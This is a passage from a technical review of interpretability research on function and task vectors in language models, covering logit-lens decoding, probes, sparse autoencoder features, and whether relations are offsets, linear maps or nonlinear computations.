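This is another antonym vector, wherever $t$ lies relative to the vectors for synonyms or capitals. The parallelogram claim concerns how $t$ for one task relates to $t$ for other tasks. Even if the task vectors were scattered at random and formed no parallelograms, combining demonstrations of one task would still give a vector for that task.

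*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) made a related proposal, that Hendel and colleagues' task vectors are linear combinations of the demonstrations. Its analysis of simplified transformers implies that inserting such a vector must fail on general bijections, which are tasks that arbitrarily pair each input with its own output.

### Several tasks in one prompt

In *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), Xiong, Cai and colleagues mixed demonstrations of several tasks in one prompt. Models often gave substantial probability to the answers of two or more tasks at once, for example a country's capital and its continent. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the hidden state with a weighted average of two task vectors had a similar effect, though it also made irrelevant answers more likely. Xiong and colleagues concluded that averaging the vectors doesn't fully explain what happens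 in mixed prompts.

Averaging the task vectors for copying the first and the second of two numbers gives each number some probability, but never applies one task to the result of the other. Averaging of this kind is therefore not evidence for composition.

### Negation in new sentences

Someone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat". This kind of composition, which philosophers and linguists call systematicity, involves no vector arithmetic. In June 2026, Yanaka and Yamamoto asked whether a single vector from demonstrations of a negation task would work on negated sentences with new combinations of words.

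They took sentences containing "not", "no" or "n't" from a corpus of reviews, using 153 for demonstrations and 1,078 for testing. The model had to find either the negation word or its scope, the part of the sentence that the negation affects. For "I do not call customer service often", the scope tasks were to copy out the scope, put brackets around it, give its last word ("often"), or label every token as inside or outside it. They tested GPT-J and the more recent Qwen3-4B with ten demonstrations, and compared the models with simple rules such as always answering "not".

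| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Scope, copied out | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Scope, in brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Scope, last word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Scope, token labels | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

They then inserted function vectors and task vectors into zero-shot prompts. They excluded the token-label format and any sentence the model had got wrong with demonstrations. At the best layers, the vectors for finding the negation word reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. The vectors for scope reached 0% to 50%, depending on the format and model.

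Yanaka and Yamamoto conclude that a faithful vector forms for finding the negation word, but always answering "not" is right more often than either model is with ten demonstrations, which casts doubt on this. If most of the sentences a model gets right contain "not", a vector that only makes "not" more likely would score very well on them. Using equal numbers of sentences with "not", "no" and "n't" would rule out this explanation.

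The failure on scope is more informative for Qwen3-4B, which handles two of the formats well with demonstrations. It has the ability, but the vectors don't trigger it reliably. Long answers may be part of the difficulty, since most formats require many tokens. But the vectors also did poorly on the last-word format, which needs only one word. The models are weak at that format even with demonstrations, so the vectors may have had little to capture.

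## Reading a vector through the model's vocabulary

Insertion tests show what a vector makes a model do, but not what the vector contains. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is one way to look inside. To choose its next word, a model rescales its last hidden state to a standard size and compares it with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. A function vector has as many entries as a hidden state, so the same step also works on it:

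$$D(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(v)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the rescaling, each row of $W_U$ corresponds to one token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are the ones the vector would favour if it went straight to the output. In an insertion test, the vector first passes through most of the model's layers, which can change it considerably.

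### What function vectors decode to

Todd and colleagues decoded their GPT-J vectors this way. The table shows the top tokens for eight tasks and the zero-shot accuracy each vector gives.

| Task | Top decoded tokens | Accuracy with vector |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid | 83.2% |
| Capitalise | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container | 70.5% |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy | 48.2% |
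| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones | 47.0% |
| English to French | "masc", "embr", "è" and two unreadable fragments | 44.7% |
| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed | 19.7% |
| Person to sport | basketball, football, soccer, baseball, tennis | little effect |
| Sentiment of a review | positive, negative (each in two forms), neutral | little effect |

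For most tasks, the top tokens are possible answers, but the antonym vector decodes to words that suggest opposition in general. The vectors for translation into French, German and Spanish decode mostly to fragments.

Whether a vector decodes to readable tokens is a poor guide to whether it works. The sport and sentiment vectors decode to almost perfect lists of answers but barely change GPT-J's output on zero-shot prompts, while the French vector decodes to nonsense and works nearly half the time.

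### Rebuilding a vector from its words

If a function vector works only by favouring certain words, any other vector that favours the same words should work too. To test this, Todd and colleagues took the decoded distribution of each vector, kept the 100 most probable tokens and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. They then searched for a new vector that decodes to this target:

$$\hat{v}_{tk} = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{tk}, D(v)\big)$$

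$Q_{tk}$ is the target distribution over the top $k$ tokens for task $t$, and $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions match. They also built a second vector to match the full distribution over about 50,000 tokens. They inserted both vectors into zero-shot prompts in place of the original.

| Task | Original | Matches top 100 tokens | Matches all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
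| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, GPT-J scores 4.8% with a vector that favours the top 100 tokens, which is about what it scores on these tasks without any vector. For capitals, such a vector preserves 70% of the original accuracy. Many of the 100 tokens are presumably cities, and the model can find the one that goes with the country. A short list can't do this for antonyms because the possible answers include much of the dictionary.

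Matching the whole distribution works at least as well as matching the top 100 tokens for five tasks, but it halves accuracy for capitals, even though the whole distribution includes all the information in the top 100. Chance may account for some of this drop, because the two capitals results have standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 points. If these come from five runs each, as in the main tests, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The top-100 target may also produce a vector that points more strongly towards cities, because it gives every other token a probability of zero.

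The results for the full match are hard to interpret for a more basic reason. GPT-J's hidden state has only 4,096 entries, so an exact match on 50,000 tokens would fix the vector's direction almost completely. Since $\mathrm{LN}$ discards length, the new vector would then be the original at a different length. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from the wrong length or from small errors in the match, and errors on improbable tokens barely affect the measure of fit. The full match for capitals had the closest fit of the six but still lost about two thirds of the accuracy.

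The full match therefore can't show that a function vector contains something the vocabulary can't express. For French it suggests the reverse, because the unreadable distribution restores 94% of the accuracy. Todd and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, which the top-100 results support, that the top decoded words are usually not enough to build a working vector. Capitals, the task people most often use as an example of a relation, are a partial exception.

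### Which answers an insertion promotes

A vector that only favoured a fixed list of words would promote the same words for every query. Todd and colleagues checked this by measuring how much inserting the vector changes each token's log probability:

$$\Delta(w) = \log f(p \mid h_\ell := h_\ell + v_t)[w] - \log f(p)[w]$$

For South Africa, the capitals vector raised the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7 and that of "London" by only 1.3. In natural logarithms, these increases multiply the probabilities by about 110 and by less than 4. For Syria, "Damascus" gained 4.9 and "London" 2.2. For the antonym of "static", "evolving" gained 4.0 and "dynamic" 3.7, while "lesser", the top decoded token, lost 0.3.

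The vector's effect therefore depends on the query, so a fixed list of words can't explain it. But these results don't show that the capitals vector specifies capitals. For South Africa, the other four tokens with the largest gains begin "Johannesburg", "Durban", "Cape Town" and "Kimberley", and they gained 3.7 to 4.2. For Syria, they include the beginnings of Tartus, Raqqa and Aleppo. A vector that meant "name a city" would produce a similar pattern, with the capital slightly ahead because it is the best-known city or the one the model most associates with the country.

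The check also reveals effects that accuracy doesn't measure. GPT-J mistranslated "wolf" with the French vector, but the start of "loup" still gained 6.3. For "advertisement", the start of "annonce" gained 6.7, although the dataset accepts only "publicité". These are a handful of printed examples from three tasks, so we don't know how often either pattern occurs.

### Decoding the vector and decoding the prompt

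Nadaf used the logit lens on two objects, one of which was the mean-difference vector itself. On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the vector's top 50 tokens, depending on the model, were correct answers to any item in the task. Even vectors with over 90% accuracy on the past-tense task decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "aber".

Nadaf presents this as a replication of the 2023 result, but Todd and colleagues found readable answers for most tasks. The difference may come from how the vectors are built. All of Nadaf's prompts name the task, with or without demonstrations, so subtracting one average from the other may remove much of the model's information about the kind of answer. The measure is also strict, since it counts a past-tense verb as wrong if it isn't in the task's own list.

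Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the hidden state of an ordinary zero-shot prompt, with no vector inserted. This tests whether the model already represents the answer in a form that its output layer can decode. Nadaf counted a task as decodable in a model if, at the best layer, the first token of the right answer was among the top ten for more than 10% of prompts, and as steerable if accuracy with the vector exceeded 10%.

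In Nadaf's published table of 72 task-model pairs, cases where steering worked but the answer was not readable outnumbered cases where the answer was readable but steering failed. Nadaf had expected to find cases of the second kind. The second column below gives the counts obtained by applying the paper's stated rule, which uses mean accuracy over the eight templates, to the paper's own figures. The published counts instead match those obtained using accuracy with the best template.

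| | Published | By mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steerable and decodable | 58 | 53 |
| Steerable only | 10 | 9 |
| Decodable only | 3 | 8 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

Under the stated rule, the asymmetry almost disappears. Three of the eight decodable-only pairs involve reversing the sentiment of a sentence. For that task, distinguishing positive from negative is enough, so passing a 10% threshold means little. Without it, the split is nine to five.

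In an appendix of the same paper, the number of steerable-only pairs is 14 instead of 10. The sentiment task probably accounts for some of the difference, because it appears among the 14 but not the 10. In the paper's figures, the lens scores higher than steering in 12 pairs, including English to Spanish in Mistral 7B (100% versus 92%), so the claim that steering matches or beats the lens for every task in every model is also wrong.

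### What a failed reading means

Among the steerable-only pairs in base models, the largest gap is for capitals in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with the vector gives 88% accuracy with the best template, while the lens finds the answer in at most 5.6% of unsteered prompts. Nadaf infers that the vector works through parts of the hidden state that the output layer can't decode.

A simpler explanation for the gap is that the logit lens reading at the last layer is the model's own next-token prediction, so a low score there only means that the model isn't about to give the answer. Without a vector, this model names the capital in 8% of cases, so the gap mostly repeats the finding that the vector helps a great deal.

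Nadaf also applied the lens after inserting the vector. For capitals in Llama, the score still did not exceed 7.8% at any layer. The model did produce the capitals, so the answer can't have been hidden from the output layer. Accuracy counts the capital anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens score measures only its first token at the next position. The steered model may usually write something before the capital, or the lens may be applied to the wrong form of the token, such as "Paris" without the space before it. In Mistral 7B Instruct, by contrast, inserting the object-colour vector raised the score from about 1% to over 90%. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the vectors work differently in different model families, but differences in how the models begin their answers could produce the same contrast.

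A further check used a version of the tuned lens, which corrects for the possibility that earlier layers use different coordinates from the last. For each layer, Nadaf trained a scaling and a shift for every entry of the hidden state to predict the final hidden state. This made only one of the 14 steerable-only pairs decodable, the first-letter task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. The correction is fairly weak because it can't rotate the hidden state. It is also trained to predict the final state of the unsteered prompt, so where the unsteered model doesn't answer, even a perfect correction would reproduce that failure.

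### A trained probe and its control

A probe is a small network trained to extract information from a hidden state. Nadaf trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to predict the answer from unsteered states, and tested them on inputs they hadn't seen. A probe can succeed without using any information about the input, for example by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf also trained a control for each probe with the answers randomly reassigned among the inputs. A task passed if the real probe had the right answer in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat its control by at least five percentage points.

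The probes recovered five of the ten published steerable-only cases:

| Model and task | Logit lens | Probe | Control | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, capital | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, word to category | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first letter | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, first letter | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% | yes |
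| Mistral 7B Instruct, capital | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first letter | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B, object colour | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% | no |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, object colour | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% | no |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, object colour | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% | no |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, synonym | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% | no |

The object-colour task shows why the control matters. It has only about eight possible answers, so a probe can list nearly all of them in its top ten without using the object. In all six models, the real probe scored 82% to 88% and the control scored higher. Without the control, Nadaf would have counted all six models as successes.

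But the same ceiling prevents the test from detecting colour information that is there. If listing every colour already scores close to 100%, a probe that correctly links bananas to yellow can barely outscore its control. Scoring only the probe's first choice would fix this. Three of the five unrecovered cases are object colour, so those three are weak evidence that the information is absent.

The probes have a similar problem with tasks where nearly every input has its own answer. A probe trained without "walked" as an answer is unlikely to produce it in the test. This probably explains why the past-tense probe in Llama 3.1 8B reached only 5.6%, while the untrained logit lens reached 67.8%. It may also explain why the synonym case was not recovered.

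The test sets are also small, with about 80 to 150 examples each. Each input appears in eight templates, so a test covers fewer than 20 different inputs, and the 11.8% for capitals in Mistral corresponds to one or two countries. The large margin for first letters in Gemma is much more reliable. In that case, the unsteered state contains the answer in a form that the output layer doesn't decode, although a probe can't show that the vector uses it.

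### Splitting a task vector into sparse features

Instead of decoding a vector into words, one can split it into parts and look at the texts in which each part is active. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, did this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

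$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, $f_i(x)$ is its activation, and $b$ is a constant. Most activations are zero. The task vectors were average hidden states at the arrows in prompts with demonstrations, taken mainly from layer 12 of the 18-layer Gemma 1 2B.

Feeding a task vector straight into the autoencoder worked badly. It activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the rebuilt vector had less effect. One likely reason is that the autoencoder learned from single hidden states, and an average of many is an unfamiliar input. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ to make the right answers more likely on 24 zero-shot prompts, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero:

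$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

Cleaning the vector removed 50% to 80% of its active features in several Gemma and Phi-3 models while keeping its effect and often improving it. But training on correct answers partly shaped the cleaned vector, so its features may not be the ones the model uses when it processes demonstrations.

Many of the remaining features were easy to interpret. In ordinary text, the antonym feature is active just before the second of two opposites, for example on "and" in "hot and cold". In prompts with demonstrations, features of this kind, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call execution features, have 90% of their activation on the arrows. One of them is active just before a switch from English into another language, which describes a translation task far more clearly than the fragments from the logit lens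 do.

They also found detection features, which are active on the word that completes a pair, such as "cold", and have 97% of their activation on the outputs of demonstrations. If the two kinds have separate roles, the model detects a relation at one position and prepares to apply it at another, and a task vector taken at the arrow mainly captures the second step. This would fit Todd and colleagues' finding that the top heads attend from the last token to the demonstrations' outputs. It would also mean that "antonym" has at least two directions in the model, one for detecting the relation and one for producing it.

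Kharlapenko and colleagues tested these roles by intervening on the features. Adding a single execution feature to zero-shot prompts usually improved performance on its own task and had little effect on unrelated ones, though related tasks, such as translations, shared features. The main chart makes the effects look somewhat more task-specific than they were, because it sets small effects to zero and leaves out weak features.

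To test the link between detection and execution features, they removed the strongest detection feature for each task while holding the attention patterns fixed, so that heads kept attending to the same positions. The activation of the matching execution feature fell substantially for most tasks. The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning verbs into "-ing" forms. This is good evidence that detection features help activate execution features, at least in Gemma 1 2B, the only model in which the team traced the whole circuit.

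The evidence that the model needs particular execution features is weaker. When the researchers subtracted these features at the arrows of prompts with 32 demonstrations, the damage was much less specific to the task, and unrelated features also had large effects. Removing larger sets of features worked better. For each task, they removed the most important features in layers 10 to 17 until only 30% of the model's performance on it remained. Performance on other tasks mostly held up unless they were closely related. This took several hundred features, many more than the few in a cleaned task vector.

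## What the tests show about the geometry of relations

The geometry of a relation concerns two hidden states: that of a subject, such as "France", and the one from which the model produces the object, "Paris". With $s$ for the first and $o$ for the second, there are three main hypotheses about how they are connected:

$$\text{offset: } o = s + v \qquad \text{linear map: } o = Ws + b \qquad \text{triggered computation: } o = F(s, v)$$

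An offset adds the same vector $v$ to every subject's state. A linear map (strictly, an affine one) multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, which can stretch, rotate or flip it, and then adds a constant $b$. In a triggered computation, $F$ stands for whatever nonlinear computation the later layers perform, and $v$ only determines which relation they apply.

A function vector could itself be an offset but not a linear map, because adding a vector doesn't multiply anything by a matrix. If the capital relation is a linear map $W$, the model's weights must already contain $W$, and the function vector must make later layers use it. A function vector can therefore be a trigger, as Todd and colleagues argue, and the computation it triggers can be linear in the subject.

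| Test | Offset | Linear map | Nonlinear computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector turns "big" into "small" and "small" into "big" | impossible | possible | possible |
| Several subjects share one object | impossible | possible | possible |
| Inserting the vector in the last layers | works | fails after the layers that apply $W$ | fails after the layers that compute $F$ |
| Subtracting the vector | gives the inverse relation | no prediction | no prediction |
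| Doubling the vector | applies the relation twice | no prediction | no prediction |
| Predicting $o$ for new subjects | works with a constant | works with a matrix | fails with either |

### Linear maps from subject to object

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested linear maps on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. They took $s$ from the last token of the subject at an intermediate layer, and $o$ from the last token of the prompt at the final layer. They calculated $W$ from the model itself as a Jacobian, the matrix that gives how much each entry of $o$ changes when each entry of $s$ changes slightly:

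$$W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\left[F(s) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\, s\right]$$

Both averages are over eight subjects. Hernandez and colleagues then predicted $o$ for other subjects as $\beta W s + b$, where $\beta$ is a single number for the whole model, and counted how often the prediction's top token matched the model's own.

With $\beta = 2.25$, the match averaged 59% over all relations and was above 50% in 48% of them. For capitals it was 84% to 87%, depending on the template, though each trial tested only 16 countries. With $\beta = 0$, only the constant $b$ remains, so the prediction is the same word for every subject. The match then fell to 17%, which shows that most of it depends on the matrix.

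Some relations showed no sign of linearity, so the right account of capitals, whatever it is, doesn't extend to every relation the model can recall. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched it more than 6% of the time. Linear methods did worst on relations whose objects are names of people or companies.

The need for $\beta$ also suggests some nonlinearity. If $F$ were exactly linear, its Jacobian would be the same everywhere and $\beta$ would be 1. Between pairs of countries, $o$ changed about 4.2 times as much as $W$ predicted. The map evidently gets the direction of the change roughly right but underestimates its size, possibly because the model rescales its hidden states.

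Hernandez and colleagues also tested a constant offset, the average of $o - s$ over the same eight examples. It matched the model less often than the linear map did for every type of relation. The comparison puts the offset at somewhat of a disadvantage, because $s$ and $o$ come from different layers and the offset must also account for any change of coordinates between them. Kwon and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because it uses a single layer. A matrix outperformed a constant vector by about 20 points, although the task was text classification.

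To test whether the model uses this structure, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To change this to "guitar", they calculated how the subject's state would have to change:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

Here $o'$ is the output state for a guitarist, and $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the directions in which $W$ has a large effect. These edits made the new object the top prediction in 81% of cases on average, and did about as well as inserting the guitarist's real state. A grid search chose the best layer and approximation for each relation, so 81% is probably a somewhat high estimate. An edit is also easier than a prediction, since it only has to make one chosen word the top prediction.

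The maps worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the subject. The state for "France" therefore seems to hold the capital in a linearly readable form even when the prompt doesn't mention capitals. The maps could also recover facts that the model didn't output. When a prompt twice stated that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J almost always repeated "Oslo". Across 11,891 such misleading prompts, GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time, while applying the map to the subject's state gave the true answer 54% of the time. If many facts about a country are available in this way, a function vector might only need to select which one the later layers read.

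### Offsets in late layers

The best case for offsets comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They applied the logit lens to all 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium. When they asked for the capital of Poland after one example, the top token was "Poland" in several middle layers and then switched abruptly to "Warsaw". The output of a single feed-forward network caused most of the switch. They saved that output and tested whether it would turn other countries into their capitals.

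The test prompts repeated random words, as in "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally predict "China" next, and nothing in the prompt suggests capitals. The researchers replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks in roughly the last six layers with the saved vector. The right capital became the top prediction for 21.3% of countries, and its typical rank rose from about 10th to 3rd. A vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and one for the past tense in 7.8%. Subtracting the capitalising vector made the model write words in lower case, as expected if the vector acts as an offset.

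A constant vector from a single example transfers weakly to new subjects and had no real effect for about 37% of countries. It may work partly by making city names in general more likely, since "China" already makes "Beijing" more likely than other cities. The model's answer for Armenia was Vienna, which fits this explanation. Linzen raised a similar objection to word analogies.

Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only in one-to-one relations. An exact offset can't send two different subjects to the same object, because $s_1 + v = s_2 + v$ implies $s_1 = s_2$. In three relations where several inputs share an output, such as country to official language, they found that the subject didn't appear as the top token before the answer. This fits the offset account, but they didn't try to transfer a vector for these relations. A linear map can send both Mexico and Argentina to Spanish,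 because $W$ can erase the differences between them that don't affect the language.

In GPT-J, the vector for capitalising words worked well, but the vectors for capital cities and the past tense had weak effects. Most of Todd and colleagues' results also come from GPT-J, so there is little reason to think that such offsets explain their function vectors.

### Opposites and other cycles

Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors can't be offsets, because they work on cyclic relations. Suppose that one offset turns each of two opposites into the other:

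$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $\text{big} + 2v = \text{big}$, so $v = 0$ and the two words have the same vector. Longer cycles lead to the same contradiction. Adding a "next day" offset seven times to Monday must give Monday again, so $7v = 0$. Yet with a function vector for the next item, GPT-J answered "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". Without the vector, the model repeated all three queries.

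The argument still holds if the offset is only approximate. For $\text{big} + v$ to be closer to "small" than to "big", $v$ must cover more than half the distance from "big" towards "small". For $\text{small} + v$ to be closer to "big" than to "small", $v$ must cover more than half the distance in the opposite direction, and no vector can do both.

It does require that the vector work in both directions on the same pair. The antonym vector's average accuracy of 48% in GPT-J can't establish this, because a vector that worked in only one direction on every pair, turning "big" into "small" but never "small" into "big", would score 50%. Counting the pairs that work in both directions would show whether the vector meets this requirement.

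The argument also depends on inputs and outputs sharing the same coordinates. If the output $o$ comes from a later layer than the input $s$, the two equations no longer contradict each other. The contradiction returns if copying a word is also a fixed offset between those two layers. Then $o_{\text{big}} = s_{\text{big}} + c$ and $o_{\text{small}} = s_{\text{small}} + c$, and combining these with the antonym equations again gives the two words identical vectors.

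None of this rules out a linear map. Let the first number in a word's vector give its side of a pair of opposites and the second number identify the pair, so that "big" is $(1, 3)$, "small" is $(-1, 3)$, "hot" is $(1, 5)$ and "cold" is $(-1, 5)$. One matrix then turns every word into its opposite:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

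If a word and its antonym are represented as +1 and −1, multiplying by −1 swaps them, which adding a fixed number cannot do. Similarly, if the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, rotating by about 51 degrees takes each day to the next. Todd and colleagues' argument shows that the antonym vector isn't an offset between words, but not that the task is nonlinear, as they call it. Later layers must do the swapping, and they could do it linearly.

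### Why late insertion fails

Todd and colleagues' second argument is that function vectors work best when added at early and middle layers, and their effect drops to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. They reason that an offset would travel along the residual stream to the output equally well from any layer. They conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computations in the middle layers, though the drop has several other possible explanations.

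One factor is the function vector's size relative to the hidden state. The hidden state is a running sum, so it may grow with depth while the function vector keeps the same length. A vector of length 10 is a fifth as long as a state of length 50, but only a fiftieth as long as a state of length 500. Because the model rescales the final state before predicting a word, the vector would barely affect the prediction in the second case.

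Steady growth in the size of the hidden states probably isn't the main reason for the drop, because it would produce a gradual decline, and the drop is sharp, especially in the largest models. Nadaf also calculated a separate mean-difference vector for each layer, which should match the scale of that layer's states, and still found that early insertion worked best. For capitals in the base Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer averaged 6.5 out of 32. Rescaling the function vector to a fixed share of the hidden state at every layer would test this explanation directly.

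Another possibility is that the coordinates change between layers. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) fitted a linear transformation to what later layers do to an inserted vector, and this transformation reproduced much of the vector's effect. Later layers rotate vectors inserted early towards the directions that the output layer maps to the task's labels. A vector inserted late would miss most of this rotation, so late insertion could fail even if the layers transformed the vector linearly.

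A linear transformation can't fully explain how the capitals vector works. If the layers after the insertion were linear, adding the vector would promote the same tokens for every query, but in GPT-J the tokens it promoted most depended on the country.

The vector may also be added too late. Attention heads bring information about the query to the last token, and a vector can't affect heads that have already run. Hernandez and colleagues saw a related effect at the subject's token. Their edits stopped working in deeper layers even when they inserted another subject's real state, probably because information about the original subject had already reached later tokens in earlier layers. This explanation doesn't apply directly to the last token, since no later token attends to it, but it shows that an intervention can fail just because it comes too late.

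The late-layer argument rules out an offset that acts directly on the output, but it is equally consistent with a linear map that middle layers apply and with a nonlinear computation. The remaining argument, that vectors rebuilt from their top decoded words usually fail, doesn't distinguish between these two either.

### Task vectors as single demonstrations

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration, blended from all the original ones. The derivation uses simplified transformers that learn linear regression. Each prompt gives pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = Wx_i$ for an unknown matrix $W$, and the model must predict $y$ for a new $x$. According to earlier theoretical work, the best such model with one attention layer estimates the matrix as

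$$\hat{W} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^{\top}$$

With $n$ demonstrations, this estimate has rank at most $n$, so its outputs span at most $n$ dimensions.

The theory then adds an empty token between each input and output, in the position of the arrow. At certain points where the gradient of the training loss vanishes, the first layer fills each arrow with weighted sums of the demonstrations, $\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and $\bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. In a prompt with no demonstrations, an inserted arrow state is all the model has to go on, so the estimate becomes

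$$\hat{W} \propto \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top}, \qquad \hat{W}x \propto \bar{y}\,(\bar{x} \cdot x)$$

This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of $\bar{y}$.

A matrix whose outputs all lie on one line should fail on a mapping that combines a task with its inverse, such as switching case ("a → A, B → b"). The matrix would have to send $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. Both are outputs, so they lie on the same line, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice gives $c^2 x$, which must equal $x$, so $c$ is 1 (copying) or −1 (negation). Antonyms would count as negation if opposites had exactly opposite vectors.

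The prediction held up fairly well in Llama 7B. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy with ten demonstrations and the second is accuracy with a task vector.

| Task | Forwards | Backwards | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English to Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
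| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| Antonym | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| Copy a letter | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 |

The vector fails most clearly on letter case. The model did the mixed task perfectly from demonstrations, but with the vector it chose the right letter and often the wrong case. The other mixed tasks are harder even with demonstrations, so part of their low scores is not due to the vector. Still, on the seven mixed tasks that involve translation or grammar, the vector reached only 51% to 67% of the accuracy with demonstrations, compared with 88% for antonyms and 98% for copying.

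Taken literally, however, the rank-one limit would make every output a multiple of one vector. A task vector then couldn't turn 26 letters into 26 different capitals, yet one did so with 91% accuracy. The theory doesn't explain the two exceptions either. Its proof about inverses covers only a single pair of words, and a matrix that copies 26 letters or reverses many unrelated adjectives generally needs a much higher rank. Llama must be using knowledge in its weights that the simplified transformers don't have.

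The failure on case may have a simpler cause. If the dummy query in the source prompt is a lower-case letter, the vector may encode "write a capital", which is right for only half the test letters. One could check this by sorting the errors by the case of the dummy query.

A further comparison, in Llama 13B, bears on whether a vector is worth one demonstration. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

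| Type of task | Task vector, no demonstrations | One demonstration | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 68.8 | 69.5 | 78.8 |
| Algorithmic | 86.2 | 73.7 | 85.1 |
| Translation | 73.5 | 57.8 | 75.7 |
| Linguistic | 85.2 | 56.2 | 76.8 |
| Mixed with the inverse task | 50.7 | 44.8 | 56.5 |

On knowledge tasks the vector was worth about one demonstration, though often about two, and on linguistic tasks it was worth more than two. This doesn't refute the theory, because a blend of ten examples may be more informative than one random example, but it makes the comparison with a single demonstration fairly loose. The theory is also only indirect evidence about relations such as country to capital, because the model in its regression problems must learn $W$ from the prompt, whereas a language model learned the capitals in training.

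### Clusters, angles and distances

Hendel and colleagues plotted task vectors from many prompts with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. The vectors for each task formed a cluster, which is good evidence that they identify the task. But t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances between clusters, so the plot can't show whether the tasks are arranged regularly. All three hypotheses predict clusters, because a model has to distinguish tasks whatever it does with them next.

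The angle between two vectors also predicts little about how they behave. Nadaf fitted a regression to the accuracy of vectors moved from one template to another. The task explained 40% to 59% of the variance, depending on the model, and adding the cosine similarity of the two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. Many vectors had a cosine above 0.80 with the other template's vector but gave an accuracy below 40% in that template. An earlier study of three tasks had reported a correlation of −0.57 between cosine and transfer, but with 12 tasks Nadaf found correlations between −0.20 and 0.13. Pooling easy and hard tasks can create such correlations even when the angle makes no difference within a task.

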